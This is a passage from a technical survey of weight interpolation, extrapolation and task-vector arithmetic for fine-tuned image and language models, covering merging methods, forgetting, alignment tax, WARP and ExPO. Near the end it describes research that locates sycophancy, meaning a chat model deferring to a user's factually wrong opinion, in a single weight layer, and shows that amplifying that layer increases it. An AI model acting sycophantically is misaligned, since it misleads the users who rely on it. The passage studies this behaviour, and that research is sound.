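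Their test under distribution shift is more relevant to whether one α is enough. They applied LiNeS, with a = b = 0.5, to 70 CLIP ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on ImageNet, which raised average accuracy on ImageNet and under shift. They then interpolated the edited models with the pretrained one. Averaged over the models, the resulting trade-off curve was higher than that of ordinary WiSE-FT on all five shifts, and most of the individual models improved too. They found the same with a ViT-B/16 model.

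LiNeS also brings the network closer to the pretrained weights overall, which a single α could do as well, so it has to be compared with the whole ordinary curve. No point on that curve matched the edited models, which is the best evidence here that treating layers differently helps under shift. The coefficients were the same for all 70 models, so the gain can't come from fitting many numbers to one test set. Wang and colleagues show these results only as plots, so it is hard to say how large the gain is.

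The pattern doesn't hold for every network. T5, a language model, has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. Shrinking the changes in the early layers of the decoder preserved accuracy on the new task, but doing so in the encoder reduced it. Fine-tuning had also improved T5 on the other tasks in that experiment, so there was less lost accuracy to recover.

### Coefficients fitted to unlabelled images

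Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaMerging*, let the test images determine the coefficients. Their aim is to combine K models, fine-tuned on different tasks from the same pretrained weights, into one model that can do all the tasks. Layer ℓ of the merged model is

θ0^(ℓ) + Σₖ λₖ^(ℓ)(θₖ^(ℓ) − θ0^(ℓ)).

The method starts from the pretrained model, the K fine-tuned models and unlabelled test images from every task. It runs the merged model on these images and uses gradient descent on the coefficients λ to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions. Yang and colleagues justify this by showing that, in their eight tasks, images with lower prediction entropy also tended to have a lower loss.

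With CLIP ViT-B/32, AdaMerging's merged model averaged 80.1% accuracy on eight tasks. Using one coefficient for all tasks and layers gave at most 69.1%, and training one model on all eight datasets together gave 88.9%. AdaMerging also beat the single coefficient by an average of 8.45 points over seven kinds of distribution shift.

These gains are much larger than those of learned soups, but AdaMerging combines models fine-tuned for different tasks. Such models can interfere with each other, so a poor coefficient does more harm than it would when interpolating between a pretrained model and one fine-tuned version. AdaMerging also adapts to the test images, whereas WiSE-FT has to work before any are available. AdaMerging may also be riskier than AdaWiSE, which fits only one coefficient by minimising entropy.

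Wang and colleagues compared their straight line with the coefficients that AdaMerging found on the eight tasks. Those coefficients also rose with depth and lay close to the line, as did those from another method that uses labelled validation images. In their experiments, adding the line to the single-coefficient merge raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 74.2%, a little under half of AdaMerging's gain. The line requires tuning only one number, while AdaMerging has to keep all nine models in memory and train for several passes. Much of the difference between layers that gradient descent finds may therefore be a linear rise with depth, with the rest of the gain coming from separate coefficients for each task and finer adjustments to the test images.

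### A coefficient for every weight

Fisher merging gives each individual weight its own coefficient. Matena and Raffel proposed it in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021). The idea is that a weight should stay close to its value in whichever model depends on it more. The Fisher information measures this dependence for weight j of a model as the average of

(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θⱼ)²,

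where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to label y for input x. It is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the predictions. With F0 and F1 for a weight's Fisher information in the pretrained and fine-tuned models, the merged weight is

((1 − α)F0θ0 + αF1θ1) / ((1 − α)F0 + αF1).

If F0 = F1, this is ordinary interpolation. Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.80 to 1.00, and α = 0.5. If the fine-tuned model is four times as sensitive to that weight as the pretrained model, the merged value is 0.96. If the pretrained model is nine times as sensitive, the merged value is 0.82. When both sensitivities are close to zero, so is the formula's denominator, and one can use the ordinary average instead.

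To derive the formula, Matena and Raffel treat each model as a bell-shaped probability distribution over the best weights, narrow where the Fisher information is high. They then find the weights that are most probable under all the distributions together. They keep only one number per weight, which ignores how weights interact, because the full matrix would be far too large. The approximation is accurate only near each model's weights, so they consider only models that share a starting point.

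Estimating the Fisher information requires example inputs and a gradient calculation for each. In principle, the labels y are drawn from the model's own predictions, but *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) reports that using the true labels takes less computation and worked better for merging.

*Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids the extra calculation. Common training algorithms already keep a running average of each weight's squared gradient to set their step sizes. Over eight datasets, merging with these stored averages instead of the Fisher information gave considerably better models, although results could be worse when the fine-tuned models had not finished training. The improvement is surprising, because the averages are only a rough substitute for the Fisher information. Perhaps the benefit of Fisher merging depends less on the probability argument than on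 having some reasonable measure of each weight's importance.

How well this works under distribution shift depends heavily on the images used to measure that importance. Sensitivities measured on ImageNet show which pretrained weights matter for photographs. A weight that CLIP needs mainly for sketches could have a low F0 there, and the formula would then let fine-tuning overwrite it. Measuring F0 on a broad sample of the pretraining data might avoid this, but OpenAI has not released CLIP's pretraining data.

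The 2025 comparison measured accuracy on the tasks the models were fine-tuned for. Crisostomi's 2026 thesis, which further breaks each layer's change into a few main directions, also deals with interference between tasks. Neither shows that finer coefficients make a model more robust. A fair test would use one pretrained and one fine-tuned model, set every coefficient without shifted data, and compare the result with the whole curve for a single α. LiNeS did well in a similar comparison, using a fixed pattern and no fitting. The per-layer learned soup had far more freedom but improved only on the kind of data used to fit it.

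## Can interpolation teach a model a new task without losing old ones?

Fine-tuning can make a model lose whole abilities as well as robustness. For example, fine-tuning CLIP to read house numbers may leave it less accurate on unusually lit house numbers, which is a problem of distribution shift. It may also make CLIP worse at recognizing dogs and lemons, which are not part of the new task. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

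Under distribution shift, both endpoints classify the same classes, and their average can beat either of them. With unrelated tasks, a more realistic aim is to keep most of what each endpoint does well. Suppose that the loss on the old tasks is lowest at θ0, the loss on the new task is lowest at θ1, and each follows a parabola along the line between them. Moving the fraction α towards θ1 then gives 1 − (1 − α)² of the improvement on the new task and α² of the forgetting:

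| α | Share of the improvement | Share of the forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% |

The calculation shows why a compromise can be good, because the first steps away from either endpoint raise that endpoint's loss only slightly. Real losses aren't exact parabolas, though, and accuracy may not follow the loss.

### Patching an image model

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, developed a method called PAINT (patching with interpolation). They distinguish patching tasks, which the model does badly, from supported tasks, which it already does well. The method works as follows:

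1. Embed captions for the new task's classes and use them as a frozen final layer.
2. Fine-tune the image encoder on labelled images from the new task.
3. Interpolate between the encoder's old and new weights at several values of α.
4. Keep the α with the highest average accuracy on held-out images from the new task and a supported task, usually ImageNet.

WiSE-FT also fine-tunes the final layer, which limits the model to one list of classes. PAINT doesn't change the text encoder, so the patched model can still classify anything a caption can describe. In tests on three datasets, freezing the final layer made almost no difference to accuracy on the new task.

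The researchers chose nine patching tasks on which a trained final layer beat zero-shot CLIP by more than 10 points. The tasks included recognizing handwritten digits, traffic signs, textures and satellite images. Patching CLIP ViT-L/14 on each task separately raised accuracy on that task by 15 to 60 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point.

Choosing α is easier here than for an unknown shift, because labelled data is available from both tasks. However, ImageNet has to stand in for everything else the model can do. Ilharco and colleagues tried four other supported tasks in its place and got similar values of α. Those four also consist mostly of everyday objects and food, so the similar values don't rule out losses on very different images.

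Interpolation has less of an advantage over gentler fine-tuning here than under distribution shift. Early stopping, other training settings and a penalty on weight changes gave about the same trade-offs as varying α, although each new trade-off required another training run. Two established methods against forgetting also did well. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier data, gave slightly better trade-offs than interpolation on handwritten digits and satellite images, but worse ones on scenes. Learning without forgetting, which penalises changes in the model's predictions, worked well on the same two tasks, and interpolating its result with the original model could improve it further.

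One could also add the new task's images to the pretraining data and pretrain the model again from scratch. In a small test with handwritten digits, this was very effective and lowered ImageNet accuracy only slightly. But pretraining ViT-L/14 takes about 10,000 times as much computation as patching it.

Patching worked better in larger models. To measure this, the researchers compared the best single compromise with the best α for each task separately:

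½[max Acc_old(α) + max Acc_new(α)] − ½ max[Acc_old(α) + Acc_new(α)].

If the best separate accuracies are 76% and 95%, and the best compromise gives 75% and 93%, the average loss is 1.5 points. This loss shrank as CLIP models grew. Fine-tuning also changed the features and the direction of the weights less in larger models, which would explain why they forget less. Patching worked less well in ResNets than in vision transformers of similar size.

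### Several tasks in one model

To patch a model on several new tasks, one can combine their data and patch once (joint patching), patch one task after another (sequential patching), or fine-tune a separate copy for each task and average the copies (parallel patching).

Joint patching worked best. A single ViT-L/14 patched on all nine tasks beat the original model by 15.8 points and came within 0.5 points of using a separate specialised model for each task, on an average that gives ImageNet the same weight as the nine tasks together. After joint patching, the much smaller ViT-B/32 beat the unpatched ViT-L/14 by 6.1 points with a twelfth of the computation.

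Sequential patching came close to this in the larger models. In each round, the patched model from the last round becomes the new starting point. If fine-tuning changes its weights by δ, interpolation gives

θ + αδ,

so it shrinks only the newest change. Earlier patches keep their full size unless the new training overwrites them, and small losses can add up over the rounds. For ViT-B/32, fine-tuning on the nine tasks in turn without interpolation left the model 4.6 points worse than before it started. With interpolation after every task, it ended 11 points better.

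Parallel patching did worst, although it still improved on the original model. This may be partly because averaging nine fine-tuned copies shrinks each copy's change to a ninth of its original size. Adding the task vectors instead of averaging them would remove this limit. An optimiser that chose a separate coefficient for each task gained only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Exhaustive searches over smaller groups of tasks usually found better combinations, so the optimiser may have missed some.

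### What else changes with the patch

Since the patched model still accepts any caption, it can be tested on other classes to see whether what it learned carries over. Ilharco and colleagues split the classes of each dataset in half, patched the model on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the unseen classes rose on all nine datasets, from 72.8% to 88.9% on house numbers but only from 73.4% to 74.2% on one set of satellite images.

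Transfer between datasets was less reliable. Patching on one set of traffic signs raised accuracy on another from 50.6% to 69.8%. But patching on one set of satellite images lowered accuracy on a second set by 1.3 points, even though the two share some classes. The researchers had chosen α based on accuracy on the first set and on ImageNet, which could not reveal this loss.

They also used patching to fix a known weakness of CLIP, which may classify a cat as a dog if a note saying "dog" is stuck to it. They printed wrong class names on ordinary scene photographs and patched the model on these images. Accuracy on 110 real photographs of objects with misleading notes rose by 41 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. In a counting test, they patched the model on pictures with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects. Accuracy on pictures with 3, 7 or 10 objects then rose from 59% to over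 99%.

### Language models fine-tuned on one task

In *LM-Cocktail*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to the language model Llama-2-chat-7B. They fine-tuned it separately on nine tasks, averaged the weights of each fine-tuned model equally with those of the original, and tested all versions on 30 tasks. The table gives the scores on the new task and the mean over the other 29.

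| New task | New task: original | New task: fine-tuned | New task: α = 0.5 | Others: original | Others: fine-tuned | Others: α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news (AG News) | 40.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 | 47.7 |
| Sentences from given words (CommonGen) | 21.1 | 39.2 | 41.2 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 50.9 |
| Implication (MNLI) | 32.1 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 47.1 | 47.5 | 53.5 |
| Resolving pronouns (Winogrande) | 60.9 | 75.5 | 77.9 | 46.1 | 47.3 | 50.5 |
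| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 31.9 | 85.8 | 73.8 | 47.1 | 36.5 | 39.6 |
| Factual questions (NQ) | 0.0 | 29.1 | 29.3 | 48.2 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.1 | 86.8 | 85.7 | 48.2 | 49.5 | 51.6 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 63.3 | 95.5 | 96.6 | 46.0 | 38.9 | 41.6 |
| Finishing a passage (HellaSwag) | 71.6 | 77.2 | 79.0 | 45.7 | 46.1 | 49.0 |

Seven of the nine averaged models did at least slightly better on the new task than their fine-tuned counterparts, and seven beat the original model on the other tasks. But after training on paraphrases, averaging lowered the new-task score by 12 points and recovered less than a third of what fine-tuning had lost on the other tasks. After training on film reviews, averaging also left scores on the other tasks well below the original model's.

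The original model scored near zero on factual questions and reading comprehension, but it probably knew some of the answers. A chat model tends to answer in full sentences, which a strict comparison with a short reference answer can mark as wrong. Fine-tuning probably taught the model, in part, the expected form of an answer, which would also help on other tasks and may survive averaging more easily than new knowledge.

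Xiao and colleagues also mixed in the models fine-tuned on the other eight tasks. The model fine-tuned on the new task made up half the mix, and the original model and the eight others split the rest according to their loss on five examples of the new task. The mean score on the other 29 tasks rose from 48.8 to 53.5, but those 29 include the eight tasks the added models were fine-tuned on, so some of the rise must come from that training rather than from recovered abilities.

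The parabola calculation works fairly well for BGE, a text-retrieval model in the same study. At α = 0.5, it predicts that the averaged model keeps 75% of the improvement on the new task. On three retrieval datasets, the averaged models kept 72%, 73% and 80%.

### The alignment tax

Chat models usually learn from preferences through a reward model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The abilities a model loses during RLHF are called the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues measured this tax in OpenLLaMA-3B in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023). Here θ0 is the instruction-tuned model before RLHF, and θ1 is the same model after it. In their main experiments, the model repeatedly wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the one with the highest reward.

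As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while common-sense question answering first improved and then declined. Interpolating between θ0 and θ1 gave a better trade-off between reward and these abilities than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, LoRA, penalties on weight changes, and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model's answers. Replaying pretraining text during RLHF did better than interpolation on reading comprehension but worse on translation and common-sense question answering, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data.

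The researchers then divided the network's 26 layers into three groups. Averaging only the first group improved both the reward and the older abilities. They explain this by extending the theory of diverse features to two tasks, arguing that averaging should help most where the tasks can use the same features, and that unrelated language tasks have most in common in the early layers. Their full method gives each group its own coefficient, keeps the mean of the three coefficients fixed, and fits them to high-reward answers from the RLHF model. This improved the trade-off further, but six or nine groups worked slightly less well than three, probably because of overfitting.

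It is less clear how much of the RLHF training survives. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report that it reduces the alignment tax without lowering the reward. Under their formula, this value keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made to the weights. It would be surprising if the reward did not fall at all, especially as they find that interpolation generally lowers the reward as it recovers older abilities. Anyone who uses this value should measure the reward as well as the recovered abilities, and check which model the coefficient applies to.

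They also tested the layered version at α = 0.2 on Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model based on Mistral-7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, Zephyr's win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9. A second Zephyr model gained only 0.2 points in win rate. These results are encouraging, but the win-rate gains are small, and preferences between answers don't show whether the model has kept a particular behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests.

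### Interpolating between rounds of training

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, made interpolation part of RLHF itself. RLHF usually maximises

reward − β · KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of a fixed reference model, the anchor. A large β limits forgetting but also limits the reward. Each round of WARP has three stages:

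1. Train two or more copies of the model, using a moving average of each copy's own weights as its anchor.
2. Merge the copies.
3. Interpolate between the round's starting weights and the merged weights, usually with α = 0.3, and start the next round from the result.

The merging stage uses spherical interpolation, which preserves the length of the task vectors. In these experiments, the task vectors of two copies were almost at right angles. A plain average of two such vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.71, so it moves the model back towards its start. Spherical interpolation keeps the length at 1, which gave higher rewards at a slightly higher KL. The Model Stock formula failed when Ramé and colleagues tried it because it gives an α close to zero when the vectors are nearly at right angles.

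Whether copies of a model can be merged after reinforcement learning may depend on their shared pretraining. In *LEMUR* (2026), two policies for a simulated running robot started from the same initial weights and learned from teachers with fairly similar preferences, but interpolating between them did not produce an adequate compromise. Such policies usually learn from scratch, so this result fits the earlier finding that shared initial weights are not enough without shared training.

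Moving back towards the start lowered the KL proportionally more than the reward. A formula in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a more recent study of moving-average anchors, suggests why. For a small change δ in the weights,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Multiplying δ by α therefore multiplies the KL by α². At α = 0.3, about 9% of the KL remains, while a reward that rose in a straight line would keep 30% of its gain. Large changes in the weights may not follow this approximation.

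Repeating the rounds recovers some of the reward lost to interpolation. Each round keeps 0.3 of its change to the weights, so three equal changes in the same direction would move the model 90% as far as one round's full change. The researchers tested this on Gemma 7B by scoring its answers against those of Mixtral, another language model, on a scale where "slightly better" counts 0.5 and "much better" 1.5. Ordinary training with the moving anchor scored 0.07. WARP scored 0.13 after one round and 0.18 after three, with no further improvement after that. Those three rounds took 46,000 training steps across both copies, compared with 9,000 for a standard run, so part of the advantage may come from more training.

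Ramé and colleagues use KL as a measure of forgetting, but a model's answers can change a great deal without any loss of ability. Their benchmark results also don't show how much ability WARP preserves. The WARP model scored 66.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 55.6% for Gemma 1.1, but Gemma 1.1 was trained separately. Measuring what the WARP model forgot would require scores for the model that the first round started from.

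## What happens beyond the fine-tuned weights, or in the opposite direction?

Interpolation uses only the part of a line that lies between two models. Write τ for the task vector θ1 − θ0. Every point on the whole line then has the weights

θ0 + λτ.

For λ between 0 and 1, this is ordinary interpolation with α = λ. A λ above 1 continues past the fine-tuned model, which is called extrapolation. A λ below 0 moves from the pretrained model away from the fine-tuned one, which is called negation.

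Suppose a classifier has two weights, a and b, and computes its score for "sheep" as a × (sheep-like shape) + b × (grass in the picture). Pretraining gives the weights (1.0, 0.2) and fine-tuning changes them to (1.2, 0.8), so the change is τ = (0.2, 0.6).

| λ | Operation | Shape weight a | Grass weight b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Negation | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| −1/3 | Negation | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| 0 | Pretrained model | 1.00 | 0.20 |
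| 0.5 | Interpolation | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Fine-tuned model | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | Extrapolation | 1.30 | 1.10 |

Extrapolation strengthens both the useful and the misleading associations that the model learned in fine-tuning. Negation makes the model ignore grass only at λ = −1/3. Below that value, grass counts as evidence against a sheep, so the model has reversed the association rather than forgotten it.

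### Forgetting a task by subtraction

Some of the researchers who developed patching later studied the whole line through the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, including digits, traffic signs, cars and satellite images, and then subtracted each task vector from the pretrained weights. They wanted a model that does badly on the chosen task but is otherwise unchanged, and they used ImageNet as a control task to measure side effects. They tried values of λ from 0 to −1 and kept the most negative one at which the model retained at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy.

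The table gives mean results for CLIP ViT-L/14.

| Model | Task to forget (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the task | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Negated task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector of the same length in each layer | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The direction matters, since moving the weights in a random direction lowered ImageNet accuracy as much as moving them opposite to fine-tuning, but removed little of the model's ability on the task. Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its loss on the task. That loss has no upper limit, and the training ruined the model.

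The 19% average covers tasks with very different results. Accuracy on scenes fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%, while accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%. A model that could no longer tell ten digits apart would still be right about 10% of the time. To score 2.7%, the model must still recognise the digits well enough to avoid the right answer, as with the negative grass weight above. So low accuracy doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, which matters to anyone who wants a model to forget something for legal or privacy reasons.

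Negation tended to work better on tasks where fine-tuning had helped more, and less well for identifying celebrities, where fine-tuning had added little. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that a small gain gives a less clear direction to reverse, so the method is weakest when a model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly. For such cases they recommend interpolation instead. They averaged the weights of the pretrained model with those of the model ruined by gradient ascent, which restored most of the lost ImageNet accuracy and gave a better trade-off than negation.

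### Less toxic text

The same researchers also tried negation on GPT-2 Large, an early language model. They fine-tuned it on online comments with high toxicity scores and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights. After fine-tuning, but before the subtraction, 57% of the texts it generated were toxic. As a control, they measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity expresses uncertainty about the next word, roughly as a number of equally likely options. They used the strongest negation that raised perplexity by no more than 0.5.

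| Model | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Negated task vector | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8 | 16.4 |

Negation did better on both measures than the alternative of fine-tuning on polite comments. But each percentage comes from 1,000 texts, so the number of toxic texts fell from about 48 to 8. The reduction was also smaller in GPT-2 Small, from 3.7% to 2.5%. Perplexity on Wikipedia is a narrow control that wouldn't show, for example, whether the model had become worse at recognising abuse, which a moderation tool needs to do. Negation can also weaken behaviour that developers meant to keep, because the arithmetic works the same way whether or not a behaviour is wanted.

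### Sums and analogies

One can also add task vectors from different tasks, using the weights θ0 + λ(τ1 + τ2 + …). With two image tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. With all eight, it kept 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for one model trained on all the data. Values of λ from 0.3 to 0.5 were often close to the best. Averaging across eight tasks corresponds to λ = 0.125, which is below this range. This supports the earlier suspicion that parallel patching did badly partly because it shrank each task vector too much.

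Ilharco and colleagues also combined addition and subtraction to help with a kind of image for which they had no training data. Suppose one has sketches of dogs and photographs of dogs and lions, but no sketches of lions. If each task vector is the sum of a part for the style and a part for the animal, then

τ(sketched dog) + τ(photographed lion) − τ(photographed dog)

leaves the parts for "sketch" and "lion". They tested this on 125 classes that occur both in ImageNet and in a collection of sketches, divided into two halves. Averaged over three CLIP models, accuracy rose by about 6 points when the missing data were sketches and by half a point when they were photographs. The overall gain was about what they got from labelling a hundred images.

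This approach to robustness requires knowing what the shift will be and having examples of it for other classes, whereas WiSE-FT requires neither. The approach also assumes that style and content add up separately, which is only an idealisation.

### Weight disentanglement

All of these operations rely on a task vector changing the model's behaviour on its own task and nowhere else. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this property weight disentanglement. For two tasks whose inputs don't overlap, it requires that

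- f(x, θ0 + λ1τ1 + λ2τ2) = f(x, θ0 + λ1τ1) if x belongs to the first task,
- f(x, θ0 + λ1τ1 + λ2τ2) = f(x, θ0 + λ2τ2) if x belongs to the second task, and
- f(x, θ0 + λ1τ1 + λ2τ2) = f(x, θ0) for any other x.

The property concerns interference, not quality. A task vector that makes the model worse at its own task can still satisfy it.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far CLIP falls short by comparing a model that had both task vectors with one that had only the relevant vector. For each task, they counted how often the two models' predictions differed. The predictions rarely differed in a small region around θ0, but they differed more often when both coefficients exceeded 1. This limits how far one can move along τ in practice, because longer moves increasingly change predictions on tasks they should not affect.

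The reason is easier to see for a single image from a control task. Up to second order, its output after the move is

f(x, θ0) + λ∇f(x, θ0)ᵀτ + ½λ²τᵀH(x)τ,

where the matrix H(x) describes how the gradient itself changes with the weights. Suppose the middle term is zero, so that a tiny step along τ leaves this image alone. The last term still grows with the square of λ, and is four times as large at λ = 2 or −2 as at λ = 1.

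Removing the last term would remove this side effect. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did so by replacing the network with its first-order expansion around θ0 and fine-tuning that linearised model. The table compares the results of adding all eight task vectors (higher is better) and of negating each one (lower is better).

| Model and operation | Pretrained (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Linearised fine-tuning (%) |
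|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, addition | 48.4 | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| ViT-L/14, addition | 64.4 | 85.1 | 88.5 |
| ViT-B/32, negation | 48.4 | 24.0 | 10.9 |
| ViT-L/14, negation | 64.4 | 18.0 | 7.9 |

Negation removed more of the target task from the linearised models, while ImageNet accuracy afterwards was practically the same for both kinds of fine-tuning. But unlike an ordinary network with edited weights, a linearised model needs a derivative calculation for every prediction, so running it takes more compute by a constant factor. It also tends to be slightly less accurate on a single task.

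These experiments also help settle how linear fine-tuned CLIP is. Applying ordinary task vectors to the first-order expansion considerably lowered accuracy on individual tasks, and the sum of eight vectors scored 57.1% instead of 71.4% with ViT-B/32. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore takes CLIP outside the region where the expansion is accurate, and task arithmetic must partly depend on the non-linear terms.

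Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When ViT-B/32 was trained from random weights, the single-task models reached a mean accuracy of 48.5%, but adding their task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) identifies an underlying property that guarantees disentanglement and also makes weight vectors orthogonal. Its method, OrthoReg, therefore adds a penalty during fine-tuning that encourages orthogonality, and this improved several forms of task arithmetic. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) instead fine-tunes only a sparse selection of the weights. Both methods change the fine-tuning itself, so they can't help with a model already fine-tuned in the usual way.

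### Past a preference-trained model

Extrapolation makes sense if training moved the weights in a good direction but stopped too early. *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is common when language models learn from human preferences, partly because such training usually penalises moving far from the starting model. Its method, ExPO, takes an instruction-tuned model as θ0 and the same model after preference training as θ1, and uses a λ above 1.

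They tested twelve public models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each one, they tried values of λ between 1.1 and 1.5 and kept the value that produced the highest average score from a separate reward model on answers to a set of instructions. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a GPT-4 baseline. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a win rate corrected for length.

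The corrected win rate rose for all twelve models, by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. The gains look much larger without the correction. For example, one 20-billion-parameter model's uncorrected win rate rose from 36.1% to 46.2%, but its corrected rate rose only from 24.9% to 27.2%. For seven models, the best λ was 1.5, the highest value in the search, so a larger one might have scored better.

Other abilities sometimes got worse. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell for six models and rose for six, with changes ranging from a loss of 7.7 points to a gain of 15.9. A small average change across several benchmarks therefore does not rule out a large change on one of them.

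Zheng and colleagues then trained the same instruction-tuned model on different amounts of preference data. Its own corrected win rate was 8.7%.

| Share of the data | Chosen λ | Win rate at λ = 1 (%) | Win rate at the chosen λ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 9 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 17.3 | 20.2 |

The distance moved is λ times the length of τ, and τ is probably very short for a model trained on so little data, so even a λ of 26 may not move the weights far. The safe range of λ therefore can't be carried over from one model to another. The most surprising result is in the third row, where a model trained on a fifth of the data and then extrapolated beat the fully trained model, whether or not that model was also extrapolated. In a later version of the work, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025),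 a model trained for only 20% of the steps and then extrapolated also outperformed the fully trained one.

The reward rose with λ up to a peak and then fell. With 40% of the data, the peak came early, and even a small step past the fine-tuned weights made answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. The preferred answers in the training data were somewhat longer than the rejected ones, averaging 319 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 277. The model had probably learned to favor longer answers, and extrapolation amplified this along with everything else in τ. Using a higher learning rate or more passes over the data had a similar effect. It raised the reward at λ = 1, but the peak was lower than for the model trained with a lower learning rate or fewer passes and then extrapolated.

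The choice of endpoints also matters. Extrapolating from a base model past its instruction-tuned version lowered the reward, and extrapolating between separately trained chat models gave no improvement, even when they shared a base model. No training run went from one of these chat models to the other, so there is less reason to expect improvement to continue in that direction. When the two models had different base models, the extrapolated model collapsed.

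Crisostomi interprets τ as an approximate gradient. If fine-tuning were a single gradient step, extrapolating to λ = 2 would double its learning rate, and negating τ (λ = −1) would be one step of gradient ascent. One ascent step can be harmless even when thousands are not, which may be why CLIP remained usable after negation but not after repeated gradient ascent.

### Turning a trait up or down

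A direction in weight space doesn't have to come from fine-tuning. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, looked for one inside individual weight matrices of chat models. Sycophancy is the tendency to defer to a user's opinion even when it is factually wrong. Any matrix W can be written as a sum of simple patterns,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each σ gives the strength of a pattern and the strongest come first. Multiplying the strength of the first pattern by c changes the weights by (c − 1)σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. This has the same form as λτ, with λ = c − 1, so weakening a pattern and amplifying it are moves in opposite directions along one line.

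Noël examined eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In ten of them, sycophancy depended mainly on the dominant patterns of one matrix in a single layer. The more Noël weakened these patterns, the less often the model chose the sycophantic answer, and amplifying them made the model more sycophantic. This is a much smaller edit than a task vector, which usually changes every layer. But choosing between given answers is a limited test of how a model behaves in conversation. The strongest pattern in a layer also probably affects more than one trait, so control tasks are as necessary here as they are for negation.

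### Why results between the endpoints do not carry over

We can infer little about λ = 2 or λ = −1 from the evidence that interpolation works, because several of the arguments for interpolation reverse outside the endpoints. For example, both models might classify a photo of a lemon correctly, with the zero-shot model scoring "lemon" 3 points above "orange" and the fine-tuned model scoring it 1 point above. If fine-tuning changed only the final layer, "lemon" leads by between 1 and 3 points in every interpolated model, so they all classify the photo correctly too. But at λ = 2 the lead is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, and the model predicts "orange".

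The effect of curvature also reverses outside the range from λ = 0 to λ = 1. If the loss curves upwards like a bowl, it lies below the straight line through its endpoint values inside that range and above the line outside it. Suppose the loss is 1 + (1 − λ)², which is 2 for the pretrained model and 1 for the fine-tuned one. Halfway between them, the loss is 1.25, better than the average of 1.5. At λ = 2, the straight line gives a loss of 0, but the actual loss is 2, the same as the pretrained model's.

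The possible error also grows quickly. The earlier limit on how far the loss can rise above the straight line contained the factor α(1 − α). Outside the endpoints, this factor becomes λ(λ − 1), and K bounds upward curvature instead of downward. For the same K, the limit is three times as large at λ = 1.5 as at the halfway point, eight times as large at λ = 2 or −1, and 35 times as large at λ = 3.5. The bound K must also hold over the longer stretch, which measurements between the endpoints can't establish.

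For robust image classification, the trade-off curves give little reason to extrapolate in either direction. The large CLIP model's accuracy was already falling on ImageNet and under distribution shift as α approached 1, so going past the fine-tuned weights would probably lower both further. Both rose as α increased from 0, so making α negative would probably lower them too.

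## When does interpolation stop working?

Interpolating between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights can produce a model that is worse than the fine-tuned one. If the cause is a loss barrier, meaning that loss is higher somewhere between the two models than at either one, gentler fine-tuning may remove it. Gentler fine-tuning won't help if the pretrained model can't do the task at all, or if both models make the same mistakes.

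### A barrier on the path

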